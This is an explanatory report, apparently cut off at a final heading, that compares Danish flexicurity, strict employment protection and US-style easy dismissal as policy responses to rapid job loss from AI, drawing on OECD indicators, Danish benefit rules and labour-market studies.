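# Flexicurity and employment protection as responses to rapid job loss from AI

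## Two ways to protect workers from job loss

Governments protect employees from job loss in two main ways. Employment protection makes dismissal slower, more expensive or legally riskier for the employer, and usually restricts temporary hiring too. Flexicurity, a blend of "flexibility" and "security", leaves dismissal fairly easy and spends public money on generous unemployment benefits and help moving into new work. Denmark is the best-known example of flexicurity. The United States does little of either, so it is a useful third case.

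Suppose a clerk has spent four years at an insurance company checking claims and drafting replies. The company buys an AI system that does most of this work, and her manager decides that the department needs fewer people.

Under strict employment protection, a worker's security depends largely on her contract. If it is open-ended (has no end date), the company needs a valid reason to dismiss her, and in some countries it must first try to move or retrain her. *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026), a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that eight of the OECD's mostly rich member countries, including Germany and Sweden, always require an employer to consult a third party or get its permission before dismissing even one person for economic reasons. Her notice period then begins, on full pay. When it ends, she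 may collect severance pay, which usually grows with years of service, and she can still ask a court to rule the dismissal unfair. The company may therefore prefer to move her to another job and let the department shrink as people retire.

Under flexicurity, a company can dismiss a worker more easily, and she leaves with little or no severance pay. The state then pays her unemployment benefit that replaces a large share of her old salary (economists call this share the replacement rate), provided she qualifies and keeps looking for work. An employment office helps her search, pays for training or subsidises a new job. These programmes are known as active labour market policy.

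In the United States the company can normally let her go with no notice and no severance pay, unless her contract promises them. Because she did not choose to leave, she can claim unemployment benefits, but they are modest and run out fairly soon. Finding the next job is largely up to her.

| Part of the system | Strict employment protection | Flexicurity | Easy dismissal, little support |
|---|---|---|---|
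| Notice | Longer, rising with service | Moderate | None by law for a single dismissal |
| Severance pay | Substantial, rising with service | Small or none | None by law |
| Valid grounds for dismissal | Employer must show a good reason | Employer needs a reason, with lighter scrutiny | Any reason the law does not forbid |
| Court review | Compensation, sometimes reinstatement | Available, with less at stake for the employer | Mainly discrimination and breach of contract |
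| Limits on temporary contracts | Often tight on paper | Fairly light | Almost none |
| Unemployment benefits | Differ from country to country | Generous | Low and brief |
| Active labour market policy | Differs from country to country | Large | Small |

Countries mix the two approaches. Latvia and Mexico, for example, have relatively strict rules for open-ended contracts but let employers use one very short fixed-term contract after another without limit, so a firm can end a worker's employment at virtually any time and at almost no cost.

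### Who pays, and whom each regime misses

A dismissal imposes costs on people other than the employer. The European Commission's *Employment protection legislation* (2018) says the worker loses income, benefits tied to length of service, and sometimes the value of skills and experience specific to the old job. The public also loses, because it funds benefits and employment programmes and collects less tax. A company comparing a clerk's salary with the price of software has no reason to count these losses. Notice and severance pay shift part of the cost to the employer, which a 2020 OECD chapter gives as one reason for having dismissal rules.

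Under strict employment protection, the employer pays first. For a worker with four years of service, Georgieff puts the OECD average at 1.3 months of notice and 1.1 months' pay in severance. The combined amount ranges from nothing in the United States to six months' pay in Türkiye. Protection increases with length of service. His ratios imply roughly 2.7 months of notice and 3.7 months' severance pay after twenty years, against 0.8 and 0.3 after nine months. Italy also charges the employer a tax on dismissing a permanent employee.

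A month of notice can cost a company less than a month of severance pay, because a worker on notice can still do useful work. Notice may also help the worker more. Georgieff cites a Swedish quasi-experimental study by Cederlöf and colleagues (2024), in which longer notice led to less time out of work and higher pay afterwards. Job search was also more effective during the notice period than during unemployment. These findings support one particular kind of employment protection, longer notice, which flexicurity does not rule out.

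Strict protection mostly misses workers on temporary contracts, which have a fixed end date or run through an agency. If the clerk had one, the insurance company could simply wait for it to expire. France then makes the employer pay a bonus, normally 10% of everything the worker has earned under the contract, but most OECD countries require nothing. The result can be dualism, a labour market split between well-protected permanent workers and temporary ones whom firms can easily let go. The law is not the only factor, though. Latvia has loose rules, yet only 2.4% of its employees were on fixed-term contracts in 2024, against an OECD average of 11%. Protection can also depend on firm size. *Arbeitsmarktflexibilität*, from the German state development bank KfW, notes that German businesses with fewer than ten staff already have more flexible employment law, so a clerk at a small brokerage has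 less protection than one at a large insurer.

Taxpayers and whoever pays unemployment insurance contributions bear most of the cost of flexicurity. Flexicurity does not cover people who have not worked or contributed long enough to qualify for benefits, and it does less for people who cannot reach the available jobs. The OECD (2026) found that workers displaced by structural shocks, such as import competition or new digital technology, often struggle to move into the new activities that appear later, because few of them change industry or region. Benefits can support these workers for a while, but job-search help does little for those who cannot take jobs in other industries or regions.

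If the state pays for the clerk's time out of work, the company has less reason to retrain her or reconsider letting her go. One answer is to charge firms according to how many people they let go. France has done this since September 2022 in the sectors that rely most on short contracts. Firms with separation rates above their sector's average pay higher unemployment insurance contributions, and those below it pay lower ones. A country could add such a charge to flexicurity without making any single dismissal harder.

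In the United States, workers bear most of the cost of losing a job through spent savings and lower income. The system fails to protect people who have neither savings nor the bargaining power to negotiate severance into a contract. Most states also deny unemployment benefits to people who quit without good cause, so the clerk could lose hers if she resigns when the software arrives.

### How the OECD scores dismissal rules

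The standard measure for comparing employment protection across countries is a set of indicators from the OECD. The OECD compiles them from its own reading of statutes, collective agreements and court rulings, with help from national officials and outside experts. Each indicator runs from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most restrictive).

The score for individual dismissals of permanent workers has four parts, each worth a quarter:

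- procedure before notice, such as whether the employer must consult anyone and how long that takes;
- the length of notice and the amount of severance pay;
- the rules on unfair dismissal, including what counts as a fair reason and what a court can award;
- enforcement, including how long a worker has to file a claim and who must prove the case.

Each part is made up of smaller items with their own scales. On one item, about dismissals for economic reasons, a country scores 0 if the employer needs no justification or any justification will do, 2 if judges can question only irrational decisions or false reasons, 4 if they can ask whether the business needed the dismissal, and 6 if economic reasons are no justification at all. The step from 2 to 4 could decide the insurance clerk's case, because the court could then ask whether the company had to let her go, not only whether it was telling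 the truth about the software.

A separate score covers collective dismissals, in which a firm dismisses several people at around the same time. The OECD averages the rules for dismissing 10, 45 and 120 workers within a month. The overall score for permanent workers is then

overall score = 5/7 × individual score + 2/7 × collective score

so a country with 2.0 for individual dismissals and 3.0 for collective ones would get about 2.3. Collective rules are stricter in 31 of the 36 countries that Georgieff analysed, mostly because of procedure. If the insurer dismissed 120 clerks instead of one, the average wait before it could even give notice would rise from 9 days to 30.

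The ranking of countries is more reliable than their exact scores, because the OECD converts mostly qualitative information into numbers and advises caution over small differences. Apollo's *It is easier to fire and hire workers in the US* (2024), an investment firm's chart based on OECD data, shows the ranking for permanent workers. Of the seven countries in the table below, only Sweden made a reform relevant to this score between 2019 and 2025, and its effects cancelled out, so the ranking still holds for 2025.

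| Country, strictest first | Permanent workers, against the OECD average | One rule on temporary work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Above | Fixed-term contracts of up to 12 months need no special reason |
| France | Above | Employers must justify a fixed-term contract, with limited exemptions |
| Sweden | Above | No limit on the number of successive contracts, but a 12-month cap on the most common type |
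| Spain | Above | Temporary contracts only for temporary staffing needs |
| Germany | Above | Agency work needs no justification |
| Denmark | Below | Agency work needs no justification |
| United States | Below (lowest in the OECD) | No limit on the number of successive contracts |

Denmark's flexicurity system still gives permanent workers some protection against dismissal. Its score for permanent workers is below the OECD average, and Georgieff lists it among the few European countries with light regulation of individual dismissals, but the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the United States all score lower in Apollo's chart. When a Danish worker challenges a dismissal, the employer alone bears the burden of proof. However, probation generally lasts nine months, longer than in most of the EU, and a worker must file a claim before the dismissal takes effect. Denmark differs from the United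 States partly in its dismissal rules, but much more in the support it provides after a dismissal.

The score leaves out that support. The OECD says employment protection is only one dimension of workers' security, so two countries with the same score can treat a dismissed clerk very differently. The score covers more of dismissal law than critics sometimes assume, including national and sectoral collective agreements and court rulings. It excludes agreements at a single firm, rules for small firms and the public sector, and dismissals for misconduct or on forbidden grounds such as discrimination.

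The OECD's enforcement score covers the time limit for claims and the burden of proof, but not access to labour courts or how long cases take. Georgieff's reason for the omission is that slow or distant courts change what firms dare to do but also discourage workers from suing, so the net effect on employers' costs is unclear. The items that are scored can produce odd results. The United States has some of the loosest rules overall, but it scores high on enforcement because workers can have years to file a claim, four in California and Texas and six in New York. These long periods are worth little to workers who have hardly any grounds to sue.

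In at least one case, what firms spend on restructuring does not match the OECD's ranking of employment protection. KfW reports a comparison by Coatanlem and Coste of 250 restructuring plans from ten European countries and the United States. German costs per employee were many times as high as in the United States, Switzerland, Denmark or Sweden, yet the OECD's data rank Sweden as stricter than Germany. Both can be accurate, because large restructurings are only part of what the OECD measures, but the OECD score alone is not a reliable guide to what it costs a German or Swedish company to close a claims department.

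### Three yardsticks

Three questions matter most in comparing the regimes. One is how quickly workers and jobs move between firms, occupations and industries. Quick movement helps the clerk if there are good openings, and helps the economy if those openings are at more productive firms. SGI's *Adaptive Labor Markets* (2024), part of a project that rates the policies of OECD and EU countries, gives Denmark 9 out of 10 for this, though the score is a judgement about institutions, not a measure of how fast people found work. TUAC's *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026), from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD, defends slower movement, arguing that strict rules reduce hiring but also prevent layoffs in recessions, with little net effect on employment.

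Earnings loss is the gap between a displaced worker's later pay and the pay of similar workers who kept their jobs. A displaced worker is someone who lost a stable job through no fault or choice of their own. Months without work count as zero pay. Suppose the clerk earned €3,000 a month, spends four months unemployed and then takes a job at €2,700. She earns €21,600 that year while a colleague who stayed earns €36,000, so her loss is €14,400, or 40%. The calculation excludes unemployment benefits and severance pay, so a worker under flexicurity can have a large earnings loss and still have a tolerable household budget. It also leaves out people who never lost their jobs, and they are the people strict protection mainly affects. A fair comparison therefore needs the number of workers displaced as well as the loss for each.

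Political durability is whether voters, unions, employers and governments keep an arrangement in place, especially when it becomes expensive. Many OECD countries relaxed dismissal rules for permanent workers in the decade after the 2008–2009 financial crisis. Between 2019 and 2025 almost none relaxed them much, and many tightened the rules on temporary contracts. Flexicurity's weak point is that it costs the public more in a slump, when tax revenue falls.

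The OECD's *From resilience to risk* (2026) reports only a slight rise in unemployment across its member countries, but AI could make job loss fast because a company can install new software throughout its offices without building a plant or moving production abroad. Job losses could also be correlated. Insurers, banks and public offices employ clerks for much the same tasks and can all buy the same system, so many people with similar skills could lose their jobs at the same time and compete for the same openings.

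## Denmark: how the system was built and how it works

Accounts of Danish flexicurity, including *Flexicurity*, the official overview from the Danish labour market agency STAR, often describe easy dismissal, income support and active labour market policy as a "golden triangle". No government designed the three as a package. They emerged decades apart and for different reasons, and Danish governments have been changing income support and active labour market policy ever since.

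### Three parts, almost a century apart

In 1899, after a three-month industrial conflict, Danish unions and employers' organisations signed the September Compromise, in which employers accepted the unions as bargaining partners and the unions accepted the employers' right to manage the work, including hiring and firing. CORE Econ's *Employment security and labour market flexibility in Denmark*, a textbook chapter, traces the two sides' habit of cooperation to this settlement. Unions and employers still negotiate most working conditions themselves, and Denmark has no statutory minimum wage.

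Income security came next. Unemployment insurance funds with close ties to the unions already existed, but around 1970 the state took over most of their costs. It also took on the extra cost when unemployment rises, so members' contributions do not jump in a slump. This made it easier for unions to accept layoffs, because taxpayers would support their members afterwards.

Flemming Larsen, a professor at Aalborg University, explains in his lecture *The "Danish model"* that policymakers saw the mass unemployment of the 1970s and 1980s as cyclical, so they concentrated on protecting incomes until demand recovered. Benefits officially had a time limit, but a subsidised job renewed the entitlement, so in practice people could stay on benefits indefinitely. In the late 1980s, short upturns produced labour shortages in some industries while unemployment stayed high. Government commissions concluded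 that many unemployed people lacked the right skills or had too little incentive to look for work.

The 1994 reform followed from that diagnosis. Each unemployed person got an individual action plan, and the state spent heavily on training. The reform also limited benefits to seven years, with a possible two more, and governments cut the limit to five years and then four by the end of the decade. Requiring unemployed people to take part in training, work placements or subsidised jobs is called activation. Poul Nyrup Rasmussen, the Social Democratic prime minister at the time, coined the word "flexicurity" for the combination.

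Unemployment fell from 12.4% in 1993 to under 3% in 2007, which made Denmark famous among labour economists. Part of the early fall came from moving people into activation programmes or subsidised leave, which the registered figure left out, but most of it was real.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the reforms caused. Andersen and Svarer (2007) argued in *Flexicurity* that easy dismissal and generous benefits cannot explain the improvement, because Denmark had both throughout the 1970s and 1980s, when unemployment was high. They credited the shift from passive support to activation instead. The timing fits, but the reforms also coincided with a long economic upswing, and unemployment rose sharply again after 2008 although activation was still in place. Most plausibly, the reforms lowered the unemployment rate that Denmark could sustain, and a boom then pushed the actual rate below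 it. The available evidence does not show precisely how much each contributed.

The theory is also inconclusive. In CORE Econ's model, easy dismissal makes the threat of losing a job more serious, which holds wages down and encourages hiring. Generous benefits and retraining make unemployment less painful, which pushes wages up and could cancel out the first effect.

### What happens to a laid-off worker

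Suppose the insurance clerk from the previous section works in Copenhagen, has been with her employer for four years and earns 40,000 kroner a month (about €5,400). Under the Salaried Employees Act, which covers office staff, she gets four months' notice on full pay. She gets no severance pay, because the Act provides it only after twelve years. Manual workers depend on their collective agreements, which often set shorter notice.

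A worker can draw unemployment benefit only if she has belonged to an insurance fund (*a-kasse*) for at least a year. Membership is voluntary. In 2026 a full-time member pays the state 414 kroner a month, including a small pension contribution, according to the employment ministry's annual guide to rates (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, *Vejledning om satser mv. på arbejdsløshedsforsikringens område 2026*, 2025). The fund charges its own fee on top. One month of the top benefit is worth more than four years of these state contributions, which shows how heavily taxpayers subsidise the insurance.

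She must also have earned at least 286,632 kroner over the past three years. At most 23,886 kroner counts for each month, so a full-time worker needs at least twelve months of pay to qualify. Her old employer pays her 1,017 kroner a day for the first days of unemployment, and then the fund starts paying.

The fund starts from her pay in the best 12 of the last 24 months. It subtracts the 8% labour-market contribution, a payroll tax that all Danish employees pay, and takes 90% of the rest, up to a ceiling:

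monthly benefit = 0.90 × 0.92 × monthly pay, but never more than 22,041 kroner

The headline rate of 90% is therefore about 83% of gross pay even for a low-paid worker. The ordinary benefit reaches its maximum at a monthly salary of 26,620 kroner, according to *Unemployment benefits*, a guide from 3F, Denmark's largest union for manual workers.

A supplement raises the ceiling to 26,198 kroner for the first 481 hours (three months) of benefit. According to Beskæftigelsesministeriet, it goes only to people with four unbroken years in a fund and two years of full-time work in the last three. The clerk qualifies if she joined a fund when she started the job. The table shows what she would get, alongside a low-paid worker and a professional earning 61,200 kroner a month, the top of the range that Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, advertised for a statistician in 2026.

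| Monthly pay before job loss | Benefit, first three months | Benefit after that | Share of pay over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 kr | 19,872 kr (83%) | 19,872 kr (83%) | 83% |
| 40,000 kr | 26,198 kr (65%) | 22,041 kr (55%) | 60% |
| 61,200 kr | 26,198 kr (43%) | 22,041 kr (36%) | 39% |

These amounts are before income tax, which narrows the gap a little because higher earners pay higher rates and benefits are exempt from the labour-market contribution. Even so, the low-paid worker loses about 4,100 kroner a month and the statistician about 39,000 once the supplement ends. Actual averages follow the same pattern. Nielsen, Lorenz and Holm (2020), in *Work Policy and Automation in the 4th Industrial Revolution*, cite a government commission that in 2015 put the average replacement rate at 70% for social and health care assistants and 50% for engineers. Some well-paid Danes buy private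 salary insurance to replace more of their lost income.

A worker can draw two years of benefits within a three-year period. Each hour worked during that period adds two hours of benefits at the end, up to one extra year, according to a-kasser.dk's *Unemployment benefits*. If the clerk takes a three-month temporary job, for instance, she gains six months of benefits. People whose benefits run out, or who never joined a fund, can apply for cash assistance, which pays less and is available only to those with almost no savings and no partner who can support them.

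In return, she has to look for work. CORE Econ calls this principle "right and duty", meaning that people have a right to support and a duty to try to leave it. She registers a CV, keeps a log of her job applications and attends interviews. These are with her fund for the first three months and then with the municipality. Since July 2026 the standard has been at least four interviews and one activation offer, which may be a work placement, a subsidised job or a course, in the first six months.

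An unemployed member who takes an approved vocational course gets 24,245 kroner a month, or 110% of the ordinary ceiling. Other courses under the same scheme pay 17,633 kroner, or 80%. The higher rate could make it affordable for the clerk to train as an electrician, for example, if the course is on the approved list. She would still receive about 60% of her old salary while she trained.

### What activation and retraining achieve

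Denmark is unusual in having tested parts of its employment policy with randomised trials. The best known ran in two counties, Storstrøm and South Jutland. Officials randomly assigned about half of the people who became unemployed between November 2005 and March 2006 to a more intensive programme, with an early job-search course, frequent interviews and earlier activation. The rest got the usual service. *How to help unemployed find jobs quickly* (Graversen and van Ours, 2008) found that the median unemployment spell was 11.5 weeks in the programme and 14 weeks outside it, and that participants' job-finding rate was 30% higher.

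Some of that effect came before participants had learned anything. Rosholm (2008), in *Experimental Evidence on the Nature of the Danish Employment Miracle*, studied the same trial and found that people left unemployment faster when they faced a higher risk of having to join a programme. This "threat effect" shortens unemployment but does little for a worker whose occupation has shrunk.

Much of the benefit of Denmark's support for unemployed people seems to come from interviews with caseworkers. *Experimental Evidence on the Effects of Early Meetings and Activation* (Maibom, Rosholm and Svarer, 2017) found in later trials that frequent individual meetings with a caseworker raised employment by about 10% over two years, or five extra weeks of work. Most of the other measures tested had small effects that were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

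More troublingly, a clerk who gets help may take a vacancy that somebody else would have filled. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller, van der Klaauw and colleagues, 2018) compared the two trial counties with the rest of Denmark and found that unemployed people in those counties who did not get the extra help found work more slowly after the trial began. Part of the measured gain was therefore a transfer from one job seeker to another, and the paper's model implied that a nationwide version would do more harm than good. The finding matters a great deal for correlated job loss, because helping people search does not create more vacancies.

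Retraining has a more mixed record, and the results depend heavily on method. *Costs and benefits of Danish active labour market programmes* (Jespersen, Munch and Skipper, 2008) used administrative registers to compare participants with similar non-participants from 1995 to 2005. Subsidised jobs in private firms improved employment and earnings enough to cover their cost. Classroom training improved neither in the long run and cost more than it returned.

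Matching of this kind gives biased estimates if caseworkers send people to courses because their prospects are poor in ways the registers do not record. In *What Works for the Unemployed?*, Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2023) avoided this problem by using job centres' near-random allocation of people to caseworkers, some of whom favour courses more than others. They found that classroom training raised employment by 25% two years after the job loss. The gain came from people who finished their courses and changed occupation, not from a threat effect, and was largest for workers whose old jobs were exposed to offshoring.

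The later design is more convincing, and offshoring is the closest of these cases to AI because it removes a type of work, not just one employer's demand for it. The evidence is still about training for a limited number of people in a labour market with vacancies elsewhere. Courses in Denmark also take time, and few people can finish one and find a new occupation before using up a fair part of their benefit period.

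### Spending, and the end of the job centres

By the OECD's measure, Denmark spent 2.05% of GDP on active labour market policy in 2015, the highest share of any OECD country. STAR puts the 2019 figure at 12.7 billion kroner, or about half a percent of GDP. The figures differ mainly because the OECD uses a wider definition, which includes long-term wage subsidies for people with reduced capacity to work. STAR's narrower figure is more relevant to a laid-off clerk.

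In April 2025 the government and four other parties agreed to rebuild Denmark's employment service and permanently cut its cost by 2.7 billion kroner a year (Beskæftigelsesministeriet, *Aftale om reform af beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, 2025). KL, the association of Danish municipalities, estimates that this is about a quarter of the total. The parties argued that the service had too much procedure. Unemployed and sick people were attending more than 2.4 million interviews a year, and caseworkers spent as long documenting an interview as holding it. A growing share of the budget went on running the job centres.

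Since 1 February 2026, municipalities have no longer had to run a job centre. For people on unemployment benefit, the minimum number of interviews in the first six months fell from six to four, under rules that Cabi, a Danish centre for employment policy, lists as starting on 1 July. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Ti centrale initiativer* (2025), a fact sheet on the reform, states that municipalities and funds can exempt one unemployed person in four from interviews and activation if they think that person will manage alone. Municipalities also get clear legal authority to use AI in their employment services.

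The agreement's effect on training is less clear. It widens the list of vocational courses that qualify for the 110% rate, but abolishes a separate retraining fund and a scheme that placed unemployed people in firms while the firms' own staff were on courses.

Cutting interviews looks like an odd way to save money, since they had the clearest effect of any measure in the trials. But caseworkers may be good at picking the people who need no help, and if Gautier and colleagues are right, some of the benefit to people who were interviewed came at the expense of other job seekers. Better evidence should come from two trials due to begin in 2027. One will extend the funds' responsibility for interviews from three months to four, with 100,000 participants over three years. The other will let 25,000 people choose between their municipality, their fund and a private or voluntary provider.

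The deeper worry is that Denmark made the cuts when unemployment was low. One of Flemming Larsen's major concerns is what will happen to employment policy if unemployment rises. The metalworkers' union Dansk Metal has warned against treating the reform as a savings exercise, according to Morten Larsen (2026) in *Dansk Metal*. Spending on benefits rises automatically in a slump because anyone insured can claim them, but the number of caseworkers and course places grows only if politicians approve the money.

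### The Novo Nordisk layoffs

A real mass layoff hit the system in the same period. On 10 September 2025 Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that it would cut about 9,000 jobs worldwide to save 8 billion kroner a year. The cause was competition in the market for weight-loss drugs, chiefly from the American company Eli Lilly, not AI. Some 5,000 of the jobs were in Denmark, around 14% of the company's workforce there according to Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks restructuring. Fick, Jeppesen and Gronholt-Pedersen reported for Reuters that the people laid off had worked in manufacturing, research, IT and quality control. A year after the announcement the company's total workforce was down by 13,000, according to The Irish Times' *Novo cuts 13,000 jobs in a year* (2026).

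According to Eurofound, the Danish cuts started to take effect within three months of the announcement. Unemployment rose later because of notice periods. In B.T.'s *Novos fyringsrunde ser fortsat ud til at påvirke ledigheden* (2026), Jesper Grunnet-Lauridsen, chief analyst at 3F, said the layoffs had pushed up unemployment since the new year as notice periods ended. He thought most of the effect had passed by June. In May 2026, Denmark had the equivalent of 93,300 full-time unemployed people, or 3.1%, up 800 from April.

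That is a mild result for a cut of this size, but it is weaker evidence for flexicurity than it looks. National unemployment does not show how many of the 5,000 found work, how long they took or what they now earn. Even if all of them had been unemployed at once, they would have been only about one in twenty of the country's unemployed. Their skills also varied, so their job losses were not correlated in the way that losses from AI could be.

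The Novo case shows the effect of the benefit ceiling. A professional laid off at the pay advertised for the statistician's job would receive full salary during notice and then between a third and two thirds of it in benefits. How long she could afford to search for a new job would depend largely on her savings.

### Who is losing cover

Critics say Denmark has kept the flexibility but let the security weaken. Their clearest example is the unemployment benefit period, which was unlimited in practice before 1994, had fallen to four years by the late 1990s, and was cut to two years by a 2010 reform. Nielsen and colleagues add that requalifying has become harder and that claimants must meet more requirements while on benefits. They calculate that unemployment benefits fell from almost 70% of all benefits in household income in 1994 to under 30% in 2017. Low unemployment explains some of this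 fall, as they partly acknowledge, but people also moved onto sickness benefit and cash assistance.

The share of the labour force with unemployment insurance fell from just over 81% in 2010 to just under 71% in 2024, according to *Gør dagpengeforsikringen billigere* (Børsen, 2026) by Jane Heitmann, who chairs the union and insurance fund Krifa. Krifa made the calculation itself and has an interest in the matter because it wants cheaper insurance, but a ten-point fall is still large. Almost three workers in ten would have to rely on a partner, their savings or cash assistance if they lost their jobs. The benefit ceiling probably contributes to the fall, because insurance that replaces 36% of a salary is less attractive than insurance that replaces 83%.

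Training has weakened as well. Nielsen and colleagues show that enrolment in public labour market courses, relative to employment, was much lower in the upswing after 2013 than in the one before the 2008 crisis, and recovered only slightly after 2017. In their 2019 survey, 10% of unemployed respondents considered their skills obsolete, but only 35% agreed that they were getting the education they needed to fill the jobs on offer. Among employees who used data from AI systems, 45% had learned to work with new technology mainly from colleagues and 25% mainly from formal training. Unemployed people have no colleagues to learn from, which is a limitation of any system that retrains people after they have left their firms.

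Some workers never had full cover. Resolution Foundation's *Flexicurity and the future of work*, an essay on what Britain might learn from Denmark, notes that the share of workers in jobs of under 15 hours a week has more than doubled since 2000. Platform work and solo self-employment have also grown. Someone who works eight hours a week at 150 kroner an hour earns 187,200 kroner in three years, which is too little to qualify for full-time insurance and just short of the 191,088 kroner required for part-time insurance. Recent graduates can claim, but at lower rates. A graduate under 30 without children gets 15,759 kroner a month, which drops to 10,838 after three months.

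Defenders of the model can fairly answer some of these criticisms. A shorter benefit period was part of the activation bargain from the start, and two years is still long by American standards. The three-month supplement is a recent improvement aimed at the middle earners whom the ceiling affects. For 2026 the ministry raised the ordinary benefit by 4.5%, but it also raised the earnings requirement by 4.8%. The Resolution Foundation essay calls non-standard work a serious challenge to flexicurity but sees signs that Denmark can adjust. Since 2018, for example, people who combine employment with self-employment have been able to count both kinds of income towards their insurance. This helps a freelance designer with a part-time job, but not someone who works eight hours a week and whose total income is too low to qualify.

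## OECD data on dismissal rules and the movement of workers

Economists use the term "firing cost" for everything a dismissal costs the employer, from severance pay to legal fees. It makes firms slower to dismiss workers and, because firms anticipate it, slower to hire them. Which effect is larger depends largely on how long a firm expects a job to stay profitable.

### How a firing cost works

Suppose the insurance company is considering hiring another clerk. She would bring in €6,000 a year more than she costs, and dismissing her would cost €20,000. The manager thinks there is a 20% chance each year that the job will become unprofitable and the company will have to dismiss her. The expected firing cost is 20% of €20,000, or €4,000 a year. That is less than €6,000, so the company hires her. If the yearly chance were 40%, the expected cost would be €8,000 and the company would not hire her,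 since it breaks even at 30%.

The result is the same over the whole life of the job. If the job has a 20% chance of ending each year, it lasts five years on average and earns €30,000, which more than covers the €20,000. At 40%, it lasts two and a half years on average and earns €15,000, which is €5,000 too little.

Faster technical change raises the yearly chance that a job becomes unprofitable. If a manager expects software to handle most claims within two or three years, the same dismissal law adds more to the expected cost of hiring.

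The size of the firing cost matters as much as the pace of change. A firing cost of €20,000 is nearly seven months' pay for a clerk earning €3,000 a month. Notice and severance for a worker with four years' service total less than that in every OECD country, though a lost court case could bring the total that high. The OECD average of 2.4 months' pay would cost €7,200.

| Yearly chance that the job becomes unprofitable | Expected yearly cost if dismissal costs €20,000 | Expected yearly cost if dismissal costs €7,200 |
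|---|---|---|
| 10% | €2,000 | €720 |
| 20% | €4,000 | €1,440 |
| 40% | €8,000 (no hire) | €2,880 |
| 60% | €12,000 (no hire) | €4,320 |

At the average firing cost, the company would hire this clerk even at a 60% risk of having to dismiss her. But if she brought in only €1,500 a year more than she cost, a €7,200 firing cost would make hiring her unprofitable once that risk passed 21%. Moderate dismissal rules therefore mainly affect jobs that would bring in little more than they cost.

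The calculation changes for a clerk who already works there. Suppose she will retire in five years and replacing her with software would save €3,000 a year. Dismissing her would save €15,000 but cost €20,000, so the company keeps her. If the software becomes cheaper and the saving rises to €5,000 a year, dismissal saves €25,000 and she loses her job. The firing cost has delayed the layoff, which may be enough for someone near retirement. A clerk with twenty years left is much less secure, because a saving of just over €1,000 a year would justify the same firing cost.

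The effect on total employment could go either way, since the firm hires fewer people and also dismisses fewer, but it is clearer who gains. Lazear (1990), in *Job Security Provisions and Employment*, pointed out that when markets work imperfectly, people who have jobs are more likely to keep them and new workers are less likely to be hired. The contrast could be sharp with AI, because a firing cost makes software less attractive compared with keeping an existing clerk but more attractive compared with hiring a new one, since a company can usually cancel a software licence without going to court.

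### Job creation and destruction in 16 countries

If firing costs work this way, countries with strict rules should have fewer jobs appearing and disappearing each year, but a simple comparison barely shows this. Haltiwanger, Scarpetta and Schweiger (2014), in *Cross country differences in job reallocation*, collected comparable company records from 16 countries, mostly for the 1990s. They measured job reallocation (the jobs that growing firms add plus the jobs that shrinking firms cut) as a share of employment. In manufacturing, its correlation with the strictness of hiring and firing rules was only −0.19, which could easily be chance.

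Countries differ in too many other ways for that comparison to show much. Firm size explained about 45% of the variation in job reallocation across the groups of firms in the data, and industry explained about 5%. A country with many small, young firms will have high turnover whatever its labour law.

Haltiwanger and colleagues therefore compared groups of firms within each country. Dismissal rules should matter most for the kinds of firm that need to change their staff often, such as small shops. To identify these, they looked at the United States, where dismissal rules are light. Job reallocation there was 40.2% in groups of firms at the 90th percentile and 13.2% in those at the 10th, a gap of 27 points. They estimated that moving from light regulation, as in the United States or the United Kingdom, to strict regulation, as in Portugal or Slovenia, would cut this gap by 14.3 points, or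 about half.

Strict dismissal rules affected job creation about one and a half times as much as job destruction. Their effect was also about twice as strong for jobs created or lost through firms opening and closing as for jobs in firms that stayed open. Strict rules thus seem to discourage new businesses most.

This design is better than a simple ranking of countries, but it removes anything that affects all of a country's firms equally, so it cannot show whether strict rules raise or lower total employment. It also depends on American turnover being a fair guide to what firms elsewhere would do under lighter rules. A check using a benchmark built from the other countries' data gave a somewhat larger effect, 18.7 points. The paper does not claim that the lost movement was productive, and describes showing that as "a much larger step".

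### Where the extra movers go

Job reallocation does not count workers who leave and are replaced. If the insurer loses one clerk and hires another, two workers have moved but the number of jobs stays the same. Bassanini and Garnero (2012), in *Dismissal Protection and Worker Flows in OECD Countries*, counted these moves in 24 countries and 23 industries between 1995 and 2007. They too compared industries with high and low turnover in the United States, and used the OECD's strictness scores.

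Loosening the dismissal rules for permanent workers by one point on the OECD's scale was associated with about 15% more hiring and 15% more departures. One point is a large change, almost half the gap between the United States and the OECD average. About 80% of the extra departures led to another job in the same industry by the following year, almost entirely on open-ended contracts. There was no significant increase in moves to other industries or into joblessness. Going from the OECD average to the American score would raise moves within an industry by about 60%.

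This supports the case for flexicurity, because one of the main objections to easy dismissal is that it pushes people into unemployment or into work where their skills are of no use. Staying in an industry matters because people who do so are more likely to keep their occupation. In British survey data from the same paper, about 40% of people who changed employer within an industry kept the same detailed occupation, compared with only 7% of those who changed industry.

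There are reasons for caution in applying the result to AI. Bassanini and Garnero could not separate dismissals from resignations, and dismissals are a small share of all departures, so much of the extra movement may have come from workers who resigned for better jobs because other firms were hiring more freely. They also compared each person's situation at two dates a year apart, so a clerk who spent six months unemployed in between counts as having moved from job to job.

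Most importantly, people can move within an industry only if it still has jobs for them. In almost every industry in the study, more departing workers went to another job than out of work. One exception was the manufacture of textiles, leather and footwear, which was shrinking fast at the time. That is probably a better guide to what would happen to claims clerks if every insurer bought the same software. (The other exception was electricity, gas and water.)

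Bassanini and Garnero also checked their results against changes in the law over time. In this check, the effects on hiring and departures were about 20% larger, but the estimate for moves out of work was imprecise, so they could not rule out that looser rules increase joblessness as much as they increase moves within an industry.

Notice periods, severance pay and procedures before dismissal had no significant link with worker flows. Reinstatement did, as fewer people moved where courts often ordered employers to take back unfairly dismissed workers. Firms also hired more where trial periods, during which an employer can dismiss a new worker freely, were longer. According to the study, scores for single rules contain more measurement error than the overall score, so the missing effect for severance pay is weak evidence that there is none. Still, combined with the Swedish evidence that longer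 notice helps workers find better jobs, the result suggests that a country can give people time and money to look for work without slowing the labour market much.

### Does more movement raise productivity?

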